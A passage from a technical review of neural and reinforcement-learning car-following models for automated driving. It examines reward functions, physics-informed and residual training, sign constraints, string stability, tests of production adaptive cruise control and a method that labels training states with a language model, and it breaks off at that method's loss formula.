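None of these studies compares automated cars and human drivers on the same motorway. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that accelerations were about equally unpredictable in their human and automated datasets, but they did not compare gaps. Automation may change how closely people follow. In the truck study from November 2026, which used a driving simulator, human drivers spent 28.5% of their following time at short gaps when few trucks were automated and 18.1% when many were.

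## Training a follower by reward

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error as it drives a simulated follower. A formula called the reward scores every time step, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the total score. Nobody has to supply the correct acceleration for each situation. The designer can also choose which gap to reward instead of accepting the gaps that recorded drivers kept, although some widely used rewards still favor human gaps.

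### The training loop

Training takes place in a closed-loop simulation. The network still turns a state into an acceleration, known in this literature as the action, but the simulator also computes a reward, r, at each 0.1 s step. The leader follows either a recorded path or a randomly generated one. Unlike plain behaviour cloning, this training includes situations created by the follower's own errors, because its actions determine the next state.

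The training program tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

return = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. In the motorway example, the cars collide about 3.5 s, or 35 steps, after the leader starts to brake. A penalty that far ahead keeps 70% of its weight if γ is 0.99, 17% if it is 0.95 and 2.5% if it is 0.9. Published car-following models use all three values. With 0.9, a collision penalty alone hardly discourages an acceleration that leads to a crash 3.5 s later, so the reward also needs a term that acts earlier.

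### DDPG step by step

Most of these models use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a general method from 2015 for actions that vary continuously. DDPG trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the car-following model, which turns a state into an acceleration, and it is the only network used after training. The critic takes a state and an acceleration and estimates the return that will follow.

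At each step, the actor computes an acceleration and the program adds random noise so that the follower also tries other actions. The noise changes gradually, because independent noise at every step would mostly cancel out. The simulator returns the reward and the next state, which the program stores with the current state and acceleration in a replay buffer. The buffer holds between 2,000 and 100,000 entries in the studies below. The program then draws a random batch, often of 32 entries, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from efficiently.

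For each entry in the batch, the program computes a target for the critic:

target = r + γ × Q′(next state, μ′(next state))

Here Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor. If the reward is 0.5, γ is 0.95, and the copied critic's value for the next state is 8, the target is 0.5 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1. If the critic's estimate was 7.5, the squared error is 0.36, and the program adjusts the critic's weights to reduce it.

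Next, the program calculates how the critic's estimate of the return would change if the acceleration changed slightly. Suppose the actor outputs −1 m/s² and the estimate falls by 0.4 for each additional m/s². Braking harder would then raise the estimate, so the program adjusts the actor's weights to make it brake harder. If the critic's estimate is wrong, this adjustment may be wrong too.

Finally, the program moves each copied weight a small fraction of the way, often 0.1%, towards the current weight. At that rate, a copy takes about 700 updates to close half the difference. Without the copies, the target would shift with every update of the critic, and training could diverge.

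### A reward for matching a recorded driver

In their Shanghai study, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the follower for staying close to a recorded driver's gap or speed. The gap version is:

matching reward = −log(|gap − recorded gap| / recorded gap)

The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign and would reward larger errors. With the minus sign, a 50% error gives a reward of 0.69, a 10% error 2.3 and a 1% error 4.6.

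Each of 20 drivers had a separate model. The most accurate version was rewarded for matching the driver's speed instead of the gap, and it received one second of history. On new events from the same driver, its error was 18% for the gap and 5% for speed, lower than the errors of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and of networks trained directly on the recordings. The history may explain part of this advantage, because the feedforward network used for comparison received only the current state.

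A follower rewarded for matching recorded driving earns as much for copying bad driving as for copying good driving. The shortest gap in the recordings was 0.16 m, and a follower that reproduced it exactly would have earned the highest possible reward. Zhu and colleagues state that their approach does not address absolute safety and needs a separate collision-avoidance system.

### A reward for safety, efficiency and comfort

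Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, scored the driving itself:

reward = safety + efficiency − discomfort

safety = log(TTC / 7) if TTC is below 7 s, otherwise 0

efficiency = how common the time gap is in recorded traffic

discomfort = jerk² / 3600

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The efficiency term is the height of a curve fitted to the time gaps in 1,341 NGSIM events. The curve peaks at about 0.66, at a time gap of roughly 1.3 s.

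The table lists rewards for two states in which both cars travel at a steady 30 m/s, so the safety and discomfort terms are zero. The matching reward depends on what the recorded driver did, so the table shows it for a close follower and a cautious one.

| Gap | Matching reward, driver at 24 m | Matching reward, driver at 57 m | Three-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m (1 s) | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
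| 60 m (2 s) | −0.41 | 2.94 | 0.38 |

The matching reward favours whichever gap is closer to the driver's. The three-part reward favours 30 m in both cases and is highest at about 38 m, almost 11 m less than the stopping calculation requires. A follower that is 30 m behind and closing at 5 m/s still gets a three-part reward of 0.42, more than it would get for a steady gap of 60 m.

This reward therefore trains the model to keep the most common human gap, although the model doesn't copy any individual driver. The recordings also come from slow traffic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Decision-Making Strategy for Car Following Based on Naturalist Driving Data*, found that speeds in the same events were mostly between 6 and 9.5 m/s. A time gap that is common in slow traffic isn't necessarily suitable for a motorway at 30 m/s.

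On the test events, the trained follower kept time gaps of 1 to 2 s, while the human drivers' ranged from 0 to 6 s. Its minimum TTC fell below 5 s in about 8% of events, compared with 35% for the human drivers, so it was safer by the measure it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues selected the training stage that scored best on the test events, which may make these results slightly too favourable.

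The follower's jerk was lower than the human drivers', but the reward penalizes jerk only weakly. A constant jerk of 33 m/s³, the average for the reinforcement-learning model on FollowNet's HighD events, lowers the reward by only 0.30 per step, less than half the reward for the best time gap.

### Training for free driving and full braking

In both of these studies, the follower can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it can't respond fully to an emergency. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) allowed braking of up to 9 m/s² in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*. They trained the follower behind a leader whose speed varied at random between 0 and 16.6 m/s. With the published settings and a time step of 0.1 s, the leader's speed typically changes by 1.2 m/s per step, which is equivalent to accelerating or braking at 12 m/s². These changes tend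 to cancel out, but they make the leader more erratic than a real car.

The researchers trained one actor for free driving, with a desired speed of 15 m/s, and another for following. The car uses the lower of the two accelerations. The reward for following is:

reward = safety + 0.5 × gap term − 0.004 × (jerk / 2)²

The gap term is highest when the gap is 2 m plus the distance covered in the desired time gap, normally 1.5 s. The safety term becomes negative when (closing speed)² / gap exceeds 2 m/s². That expression is twice the deceleration needed, so the penalty starts when the follower needs to brake at only 1 m/s².

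The car-following actor reached its highest average reward after about 8,900 episodes of 50 s each, or 124 hours of simulated driving. Hart and colleagues describe the training as quite unstable.

In the first test, the follower approached a stationary leader, started braking just under 70 m away and stopped about 2 m behind it. The leader then drove off and later braked to a stop at 9 m/s². The follower stopped without a collision, braking at about 5 m/s² at most.

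The desired gap made this emergency fairly easy. At 15 m/s, the gap is 24.5 m and the leader needs 12.5 m to stop, so the follower has 37 m to stop. If it responds at once, constant braking at just over 3 m/s² is enough. If it responds 1 s late, it needs 5.1 m/s². The test shows that the follower can handle sudden braking from its usual gap, but not whether it can do so from a much shorter one.

The researchers also tested the follower behind leaders recorded in convoys on roads in Naples. Versions trained for time gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 s roughly kept those gaps, and shorter gaps led to stronger acceleration and braking. The gap chosen for training therefore lets the designer set the follower's gap directly, much as the parameter T does in the IDM.

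When both models followed 15 of these leaders with matching settings, the lowest TTC was 1.99 s for the trained follower and 2.04 s for the IDM. The trained follower's TTC tended to be higher, except at values around 2 s. In a separate comparison with one recorded driver, its squared error for the logarithm of the gap was 7% lower than that of an IDM fitted to the same driver. In these results, the network was roughly as safe as the IDM, after far more training.

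### Adding recorded driving to the replay buffer

In *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, Li and Okhrin (2021) used Hart and colleagues' reward in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic vehicle physics. They first trained a follower behind random leaders. In a second stage, they also filled part of each training batch with samples from the Naples convoys' 24 minutes of recorded driving. They scored the human drivers' actions with the same reward, so poor human driving served as a negative example.

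A follower trained from scratch on the recordings alone failed. To compute its target, the critic must estimate the value of the acceleration the actor would choose next, which perhaps no recorded driver chose in that state. In simulation, the follower tries that acceleration and the result corrects a wrong estimate, but a fixed set of recordings cannot provide that correction. Switching an already trained follower to recordings alone also made it worse. A mix with 60% recorded driving worked best.

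The table gives the lowest TTC, in seconds, behind six recorded leaders.

| Leader | Human driver | IDM | DDPG only | Two-stage DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, 150 s | 1.73 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 3.37 |
| NGSIM 1 | 2.86 | 2.36 | 3.61 | 5.89 |
| NGSIM 2 | 2.77 | 4.51 | 7.89 | 6.41 |
| NGSIM 3 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 3.11 | 3.51 |
| NGSIM 4 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 5.35 |
| NGSIM 5 | 2.33 | 1.19 | 3.06 | 3.90 |

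The two-stage follower has the highest value in five of the six cases. The NGSIM results are the better evidence, because Li and Okhrin chose the 60% mix by comparing followers on the Naples run. The comparison with the IDM is uneven, because the IDM's desired time gap was 1 s while the reward's target was 1.5 s.

In another test, the leader braked from 18 m/s at 5 m/s². The two-stage follower responded sooner than the one trained only in simulation and kept a larger distance. Copying people's slower reactions would have had the opposite effect, so the recordings seem to have helped in some other way, perhaps by adding more varied states to the training.

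### A changing time-gap threshold and a limit on jerk

TTC gives no warning when two fast cars are very close together but travelling at the same speed. Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, tried to correct this. They kept the efficiency term of the three-part reward but replaced the TTC term with a penalty for time gaps below a changing threshold:

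threshold = s / (u + √(2 × 3 × s))

Here s is the gap and u is the leader's speed. The denominator is the highest speed from which the follower, braking at 3 m/s², could slow to the leader's speed within the gap.

Rearranging the formula shows that the time gap falls below the threshold exactly when the needed deceleration, (v − u)² / (2s), exceeds 3 m/s². The new term therefore has the same weakness as TTC.

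The researchers also tried limiting the follower's acceleration and braking to reduce jerk. They trained all versions on NGSIM and tested them on 1,881 HighD events.

| Model | Average collisions on HighD | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part reward with TTC | 15 | 0.8% |
| Changing threshold | 8.5 | 0.45% |
| Changing threshold and jerk limit | 43.25 | 2.3% |

On NGSIM, the model with both changes looked better than the baseline. It had no collisions, its average jerk was 0.57 m/s³ instead of 0.63, and its time gap was 1.21 s instead of 1.24. On HighD, adding the jerk limit raised the number of collisions fivefold. Liu and colleagues call this a slight increase and suggest that the limit slows the response in emergencies.

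The difference between 15 and 8.5 collisions is less certain, because the paper gives no spread between training runs. It also says each average covers five models, but five whole numbers can't average 8.5 or 43.25. In another test, the researchers widened the range of the leader's speeds by 50%, and the threshold model still had no collisions, while the baseline averaged up to 2.4. With a 90% wider range, both averaged more than 45 in the worst case.

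Liu and colleagues also report that the published version of the earlier three-part model forces emergency braking when the gap falls below a safe distance. This rule, rather than the reward, may therefore explain why the model had no collisions in tests, including FollowNet's.

### Comparing several attempts at the same situation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) was developed to train language models and needs no critic. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) describes the method for cars that drive from camera images. The program samples several trajectories for the same scene and compares their rewards. If four trajectories receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and their relative scores are −2, −1, 0 and +3. The program then makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely,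 limiting the size of each change.

In *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior*, Liu and He used GRPO to train a follower to imitate drivers. The reward depends on how closely the follower matches the recorded speed, with 1,000 subtracted for a collision. They tested it on NGSIM and on recordings from trucks in China. The table compares it with the IDM and with a follower trained on the same reward using PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

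| Measure | GRPO | IDM | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, squared gap error | 25.7 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| NGSIM, jerk | 16.1 | 0.06 | 8.0 |
| NGSIM, TTC | 4.70 | 4.79 | 4.99 |
| Trucks, squared gap error | 33.9 | 48.0 | 43.7 |
| Trucks, jerk | 22.2 | 0.02 | 20.7 |
| Trucks, TTC | 6.22 | 4.63 | 7.08 |

GRPO reproduced gaps best on both datasets, but on NGSIM the typical error fell only from 5.5 m with the IDM to 5.1 m. The jerk of 16 m/s³, a change in acceleration of 1.6 m/s² every tenth of a second, is far too high for a passenger car. A speed-matching reward hardly discourages this, because rapid switching between acceleration and braking has little effect on speed. Liu and He recommend adding jerk and TTC to the reward. They do not report how many collisions occurred.

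Because each attempt is compared with others in its group, a collision penalty works only when some attempts in the group collide and others don't. If they all collide, subtracting the average cancels the 1,000-point penalty, and the program gets no signal to avoid the crash.

Another option is to start with an imitation model and train it further by reward. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) does this for simulated traffic, using group comparisons and a term that keeps the model close to its original, human-like behaviour. This term also keeps the model's gaps close to those of human drivers unless the reward outweighs it.

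### Collision penalties and the choice of gap

A collision penalty changes the model's weights only if the follower collides during training. Li and colleagues' model collided 395 times in training and not at all in the test. But if no lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² during training, a follower can keep a 30 m gap at motorway speed without receiving the penalty.

*Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) adds random braking to the training, with a 3% chance at each step and lasting up to 3 s. But the braking is only 3.2 m/s², and the reward favors a time gap of 1 s. Such training can teach a follower to respond to moderate braking, but it gives little information about a full emergency stop.

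Even when collisions occur, the other reward terms can outweigh the penalty for them. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) subtracts 50 from the reward for any collision. Suppose a designer added this penalty to the three-part reward with a discount factor of 0.99. A time gap of 1 s earns about 0.195 more per step than one of 2 s, which adds up to 19.5 over the long run after discounting. The shorter gap would then score better unless it raised the discounted probability of a collision by more than 39 percentage points.

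The form of the penalty can also affect ordinary following. Li and colleagues compared a fixed penalty of 100 with one that grows with the square of the follower's speed. In one event, the model with the speed-dependent penalty settled at a time gap of about 1.2 s. Two models with the fixed penalty kept about 1.4 s and more than 2 s, depending on how the researchers limited acceleration. None of the three collided in the test. Differences between training runs may explain some of the variation in time gap, but the designers clearly had not set the gap directly.

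A poorly scaled penalty can make a crash score better than a near miss. In Liu, Ma and Lai's reward, the safety term is −1.4 for a follower driving at 10 m/s one metre behind a stationary car, but −1 for a follower that has collided.

Recent reward functions treat the gap differently. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still rewards the time gaps common in NGSIM and heavily penalises collisions. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) rewards a constant time gap chosen by the designer. *How to Brake?* (2025) considers a line of three cars and penalises the risk of hitting the leader or being hit from behind, since very hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

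*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) bases its reward on the gap the follower would need if the leader braked as hard as it could, as the stopping margin does. The follower therefore receives a penalty for a short gap even when it doesn't crash. But the penalty is only one term in the reward, so a large enough gain in speed or comfort can outweigh it.

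## Building traffic-flow equations and stability into training

Recordings contain few examples of very short gaps, and a model trained by reinforcement learning encounters only the situations its simulation produces. An equation such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives an acceleration for any speed, gap and closing speed, including combinations that nobody has recorded. Researchers have therefore added a loss term that penalises departures from the IDM, trained networks to predict only the IDM's error, and penalised responses in the wrong direction, such as braking harder when the gap grows. Some have also trained networks so that braking doesn't get stronger as it passes from car to car down a line.

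### A loss for departing from the IDM

Mo, Shi and Di (2021), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, trained a network on two losses at once. Researchers call this physics-informed learning, although the "physics" is a traffic formula and not a law of nature. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*, give the loss as:

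data loss = average over recorded states of (network's acceleration − recorded acceleration)²

physics loss = average over added states of (network's acceleration − IDM's acceleration)²

total loss = α × data loss + (1 − α) × physics loss

The added states, called collocation states, need no recorded acceleration because the IDM supplies the target. For example, if a follower is 10 m behind its leader and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the IDM with the highway values gives a deceleration of 9.9 m/s². A collocation state there trains the network to brake hard even if the recordings contain no such case. The IDM's parameters come from an earlier fit to the recordings, or the program learns them together with the network's weights.

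Where recorded and added states are equally common, the best output is a weighted average of the drivers' acceleration and the IDM's. If drivers brake at 1 m/s², the IDM brakes at 2 m/s² and the weight on the recorded data, α, is 0.9, the network learns to brake at 1.1 m/s². Where there are no recordings, only the physics loss applies, so the network approaches the IDM even if that loss has a small weight.

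A car-following formula in the training loss can directly influence the model outside the recorded data only if the loss includes collocation states there. *RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) computed both the data loss and the formula loss at recorded states for one of its comparison models. The total is then equivalent to an ordinary data loss whose targets blend the recorded values with the formula's predictions, and the formula has no direct influence outside the data.

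*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) compares plain neural networks with networks trained using a loss based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Each model was trained on one of three datasets and then simulated the following vehicles in all three.

| Training data | Collisions, plain | Collisions, IDM loss | Gap error, plain | Gap error, IDM loss |
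|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | 149 | 108 | 7.7 m | 9.3 m |
| NGSIM US-101 | 127 | 76 | 8.1 m | 7.4 m |
| HighD | 249 | 162 | 11.4 m | 8.5 m |

Training with a loss based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) reduced collisions by 28 to 40%, but the IDM itself had no collisions. After training, the network runs without the IDM formula, so it lacks the formula's braking term.

### When the two losses conflict

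Changing the weights so that the network's predictions match the drivers' behavior more closely can make them match the IDM less closely. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the data loss is (2, 0) and that of the physics loss is (−1, 1). If the data loss is weighted by α = 0.9 and the physics loss by 1 − α = 0.1, the combined gradient is (1.7, 0.1). A small step against this gradient lowers the data loss but raises the physics loss.

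Lei and colleagues looked for steps that lower both losses. Their most accurate method scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them, which gives (0.29, 0.71) in this example. This sum makes the same angle with both gradients, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Training stops when no direction lowers both.

They tested several methods on an IDM-based network:

| Training method | Position error | Speed error |
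|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, 0.9 and 0.1 | 8.06 ± 4.00 m | 0.86 m/s |
| Weights adjusted by the rate of progress | 7.75 ± 2.85 m | 0.78 m/s |
| Older common-direction method | 7.61 ± 2.54 m | 0.79 m/s |
| Sum of scaled gradients | 5.73 ± 0.21 m | 0.65 m/s |

The average position error fell by 29%, and the spread almost disappeared. Fixed weights may therefore have worked well in some training runs and badly in others.

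The fixed weights came from published code. For a separate model of traffic density, Lei and colleagues tried more than a dozen weights, and the best fixed weight did about as well as the new methods. They attribute this to coarse sensor data, but it is also unclear how much of the car-following gain would remain if those fixed weights were tuned similarly. They did not report collisions. Even when a training step lowers both losses, researchers still have to decide whether the model should match the drivers or the IDM where drivers follow closely and the IDM would leave a larger gap.

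### Learning only the IDM's error

Physics-enhanced residual learning keeps the formula in the finished model:

acceleration = IDM's acceleration + network's correction

The training target for the correction is the recorded acceleration minus the IDM's. If the IDM gives a braking rate of 2 m/s² and the driver braked at 1.4 m/s², the target is +0.6 m/s².

Where there are no data, the model returns the IDM's acceleration plus a correction that nobody has checked. At the 10 m gap above, a 1 m/s² error in the correction hardly matters, because the IDM brakes at 9.9 m/s². But the correction can be much larger in unfamiliar states and could cancel the braking unless engineers also impose a hard limit on the output.

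Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, set out to prove that the correction is easier to learn than the full acceleration. They start from the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which a function changes:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance between x and y

They assume that the IDM captures the main trend, so the correction has a smaller L than the driver's acceleration. They also assume that the correction's training loss has a lower upper bound.

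A simple network approximates a curve with straight pieces. Over an interval of width w, with a total error of at most ε, it needs up to Lw²/(4ε) pieces, so a smaller L allows a smaller network. Training also converges faster, because after N steps with learning rate η the average error is at most

B²/(2ηN) + ηL²/2

where B limits the distance to the best weights. Finally, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to c², where c is the largest possible loss on one example. Halving c cuts the required number to a quarter.

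The assumption is doubtful at short gaps. With the IDM values that Liang and colleagues fitted, and both cars at 20 m/s, a one-metre change in gap changes the IDM's acceleration by 0.045 m/s² at a gap of 25 m and by 5.7 m/s² at 5 m. At 5 m, the IDM brakes at about 14 m/s², which is more than a car can achieve. A real car's response levels off at its braking limit, so the correction has to change faster than the car's own acceleration.

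The convergence result has another weakness. Its L describes how fast the training loss changes with the network's weights, but the assumption is about how fast acceleration changes with the driving state. A small value for one doesn't imply a small value for the other. The proof also assumes a convex loss, but neural networks' losses generally aren't convex.

The experiments still support the method for small datasets. Liang and colleagues used recordings of automated cars from the AstaZero test track in Sweden to train two LSTMs of the same size, one to predict acceleration and one to predict the IDM's error. The LSTM that predicted the IDM's error was more accurate, especially with fewer than 100 training examples, but the difference nearly vanished above about 150. At ten examples a second, 150 examples cover only 15 s of driving. The models also predicted only one step ahead, with the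 follower's past accelerations as input, so the test gives no information about collisions.

### Penalties on the direction of the response

A formula such as the IDM prescribes how hard to brake. RACER prescribes only the direction in which acceleration should change. With the other inputs held fixed, a follower should not accelerate more because its own speed is higher, and should not accelerate less because the gap is larger or the leader is pulling away faster. In symbols, with a for acceleration, v for the follower's speed, s for the gap and r for the leader's speed minus the follower's:

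∂a/∂v ≤ 0, ∂a/∂s ≥ 0, ∂a/∂r ≥ 0

Each symbol ∂a/∂s and so on is a derivative, here the change in acceleration per extra metre of gap. The loss adds a penalty whenever a derivative has the wrong sign:

loss = average of (predicted − recorded acceleration)² + λ₁ × average of max(0, ∂a/∂v) + λ₂ × average of max(0, −∂a/∂s) + λ₃ × average of max(0, −∂a/∂r)

A state adds 0.02 to the gap penalty if an extra metre of gap would lower the acceleration by 0.02 m/s², and adds nothing if the extra metre would raise it.

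The program computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation, which multiplies the rates of change of each operation between an input and the output. Suppose a tiny network computes z = 0.1s − 2, h = tanh(z) and a = 3h. At a gap of s = 20 m, the rates are 0.1, 1 and 3, so ∂a/∂s is their product, 0.3. Training programs already use this procedure to find how the loss changes with each weight.

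Li and colleagues tested RACER on recordings of a full-size saloon using adaptive cruise control to follow a car that drove a planned sequence of speeds. The dataset covers about ten minutes of driving, and they held back a tenth of it for testing. They compared RACER with a plain LSTM, an LSTM with a physics loss, and the linear formula on which that loss is based. The table shows each model's typical gap error in closed-loop simulation and how often its gap derivative had the wrong sign.

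| Model | Gap error, shortest setting | Wrong sign for gap, shortest setting | Gap error, longest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 0.26 m | 0% | 0.39 m |
| LSTM with physics loss | 0.27 m | About 50% | 2.57 m |
| Plain LSTM | 0.31 m | About 60% | Crash |
| Linear formula | 1.47 m | 0% | 22.8 m |

RACER violated none of the three conditions at either setting and never crashed. At the longest setting, the plain LSTM predicted the recorded accelerations well one step ahead, but in closed-loop simulation it drove erratically and ran into the leader. At the shortest setting, the LSTM had the wrong sign for most states and still followed within about 0.3 m, so violations don't always lead to a crash in a short test.

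RACER's penalties apply only to training states, so its derivatives can still have the wrong sign where data are absent, although Li and colleagues describe its safety guarantees as complete. RACER also receives the gap twice, in a recent history and as a current value, but the program checks the derivative only for the current value, which leaves the response through the history unconstrained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures are a best case, because the tests contained no cut-ins or sudden braking before a queue.

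In *Knowledge-data fusion dominated vehicle platoon dynamics modeling and analysis*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a network that outputs three coefficients with fixed signs. A formula multiplies these coefficients by the differences between current and expected speed, gap and relative speed. The signs hold in every state, including those missing from the recorded data. But the expected gap is the average of recent gaps. If a follower has kept 10 m at motorway speed throughout that period, it is already at its expected gap, and the formula does not make it drop back.

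### Correct signs with too little braking

A network that always output zero acceleration, and so never braked, would satisfy all three of RACER's conditions, because its derivatives would all be zero.

The linear formula in Li and colleagues' comparison is a more realistic case. Fitted to the longest cruise-control setting, it reads:

acceleration = 0.018 × (gap − 2.489 × speed) + 0.105 × (leader's speed − speed)

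All the formula's signs are correct. At 30 m/s, the follower keeps a generous gap of about 75 m, or 2.5 s. Suppose the leader then brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s². The follower could stop in time with constant braking of 3.4 m/s² if it began at once, but under the formula its braking builds up slowly and never exceeds about 3.1 m/s². When the leader has stopped, the follower is still travelling at 24 m/s with 26 m left. It would need to brake at 11 m/s² to avoid a collision, so it hits the leader at about 20 m/s (74 km/h).

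Li and colleagues fitted the formula to gentle speed changes, and a production car would probably have a separate emergency-braking system. The example still shows that the signs guarantee little, because a response of 0.018 m/s² per metre of gap satisfies the condition as well as one a hundred times stronger.

### String stability

A follower is locally stable if it returns to its usual gap after a small disturbance, provided its leader drives steadily. A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the next. A locally stable follower can still brake slightly harder than its leader did, and in a long line of such followers, the braking gets harder from each car to the next.

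When a slowdown grows as it passes down a line of cars, the cars at the back lose more of their gap. Suppose each follower repeats its leader's speed change 2 s later. If the leader slows by 2.7 m/s, the follower keeps its old speed for 2 s and loses 5.4 m. If the slowdown has grown to 8.5 m/s further down the line, the follower there loses 17 m, which would reduce a 30 m gap to 13 m.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a test for this based on three derivatives of the acceleration. Here f_s is the change per metre of gap, f_v the change per m/s of the follower's own speed, and f_u the change per m/s of the leader's speed, each with the other two inputs held fixed. The program evaluates them at equilibrium, where both speeds are equal and the acceleration is zero. The line is string stable if f_s is positive, f_v is negative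 and

f_v² − f_u² ≥ 2f_s

The condition follows from how a follower responds to a wave in its leader's speed. If the wave has angular frequency ω, the follower's wave is G times as large, where

G² = (f_s² + ω²f_u²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + ω²f_v²)

Suppose a car-following model sets a vehicle's acceleration from its gap s, its own speed v and the speed u of the vehicle ahead. Let f_s, f_v and f_u be the partial derivatives of acceleration with respect to each, and let G be the factor by which a small speed oscillation of frequency ω grows or shrinks from one vehicle to the next. G stays at or below 1 when f_v² − f_u² + ω² ≥ 2f_s. This condition is hardest to meet for the slowest waves, with ω close to zero, so the string-stability criterion drops the ω² term and requires f_v² − f_u² ≥ 2f_s.

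Take a follower with a desired time gap T:

acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − T × speed) + 0.5 × (leader's speed − speed)

For this rule, f_s is 0.05, f_u is 0.5 and f_v is −(0.05T + 0.5).

| | T = 1 s | T = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| f_v | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| f_v² − f_u² | 0.0525 | 0.11 |
| 2f_s | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Result | Unstable | Stable |
| Size of a 54 s speed wave after 20 cars | 2.3 times | 0.6 times |

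With the one-second gap, the wave grows by only about 4% per car, which could easily go unnoticed in a test with a single follower. The rule becomes stable at a time gap of about 1.83 s. The optimal velocity model, which ignores the leader's speed, is stable only if the time gap is at least twice the time constant with which the follower adapts its speed.

The criterion applies to small disturbances and includes no braking limit, so passing it doesn't prove that a follower can make an emergency stop. Korbmacher and colleagues also describe a stricter condition, under which disturbances die out without oscillation, and cite work showing that it prevents collisions during following. The two-second rule only just meets this condition. In a calculation with no reaction delay, the leader brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s². The two-second follower keeps a gap of exactly two seconds throughout and brakes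 at no more than 6.8 m/s², while the one-second follower hits the leader after 3.6 s.

Correct signs alone don't make a line of cars stable. For the linear formula that Li and colleagues fitted to the shortest cruise-control setting, the left side of the criterion is 0.021 and the right side is 0.104, so the formula is unstable. A network that imitates this car accurately will probably copy its instability, even if all the signs are correct.

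To apply the criterion to a network, a program first searches for equilibrium states. For example, it sets both speeds to 20 m/s and tries different gaps until the network outputs zero acceleration. Automatic differentiation then gives f_s, f_v and f_u for that state. If the criterion fails, the program adds the shortfall to the loss and uses automatic differentiation again to find how to change the weights to reduce it. The 2026 model of five-car lines by Wang, Ma and colleagues likewise penalises speed waves that grow.

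### Tests of production cruise control

Early simulations suggested that adaptive cruise control could greatly reduce congestion. In one cited by Korbmacher and colleagues, equipping 20% of cars almost eliminated it. But tests with production cars have mostly found that adaptive cruise control makes traffic less stable.

In 2020, Gunter and colleagues published tests of seven cars over more than 1,200 miles of following. All were string unstable at every setting tested. In a line of eight vehicles, a slowdown of 6 mph grew to 19 mph (the 2.7 and 8.5 m/s in the gap calculation above), and the last car fell below its cruise control's minimum operating speed. If the disturbance passed through seven followers, it grew by about 18% at each. RACER's training data come from the same series of experiments.

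Other tests produced similar results. Makridis and colleagues tested five cars from four manufacturers at AstaZero and measured reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 s, no shorter than those of many human drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues found instability again in ten cars on a Hungarian test track in 2021. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision.

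The evidence on longer time gaps is less consistent. A later analysis by Makridis and colleagues found that longer gaps made lines of cars more stable, whereas Gunter and colleagues found instability even at the longest settings. In an experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track, a single automated car with a long gap damped stop-and-go waves. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of production systems to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the cars respond slowly. Radio links between cars reduce the delay. Milanés and Shladover found that four cars were unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable with radio links.

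### KIDL

The collision comparison above comes from a 2025 paper by Wang, Jia and colleagues, which introduces Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning (KIDL). KIDL trains a small network on accelerations generated by a language model rather than recorded ones, with penalties for wrong signs and string instability.

Wang, Jia and colleagues first generated 10,000 driving states by randomly drawing speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, gaps from 0.1 to 100 m and relative speeds from −5 to 5 m/s. They chose the distributions after looking at NGSIM and HighD, but drew new states instead of reusing recorded ones, so the set includes short gaps at high speed that drivers rarely keep.

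They then described each state in words to DeepSeek V2.5, a language model from 2024, and prompted it to reason step by step towards a safe and physically plausible acceleration. Because such models make mistakes, the researchers queried it five times per state and used the most common answer as the label. In one example, one response miscalculated the time-to-collision and gave −5 m/s², but the other four gave +1 m/s², so the label was +1 m/s².

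The small network is a feedforward network that receives only the current state. Its loss is:

loss = label error + 5,000 × sign penalty + 0.9 × stability penalty

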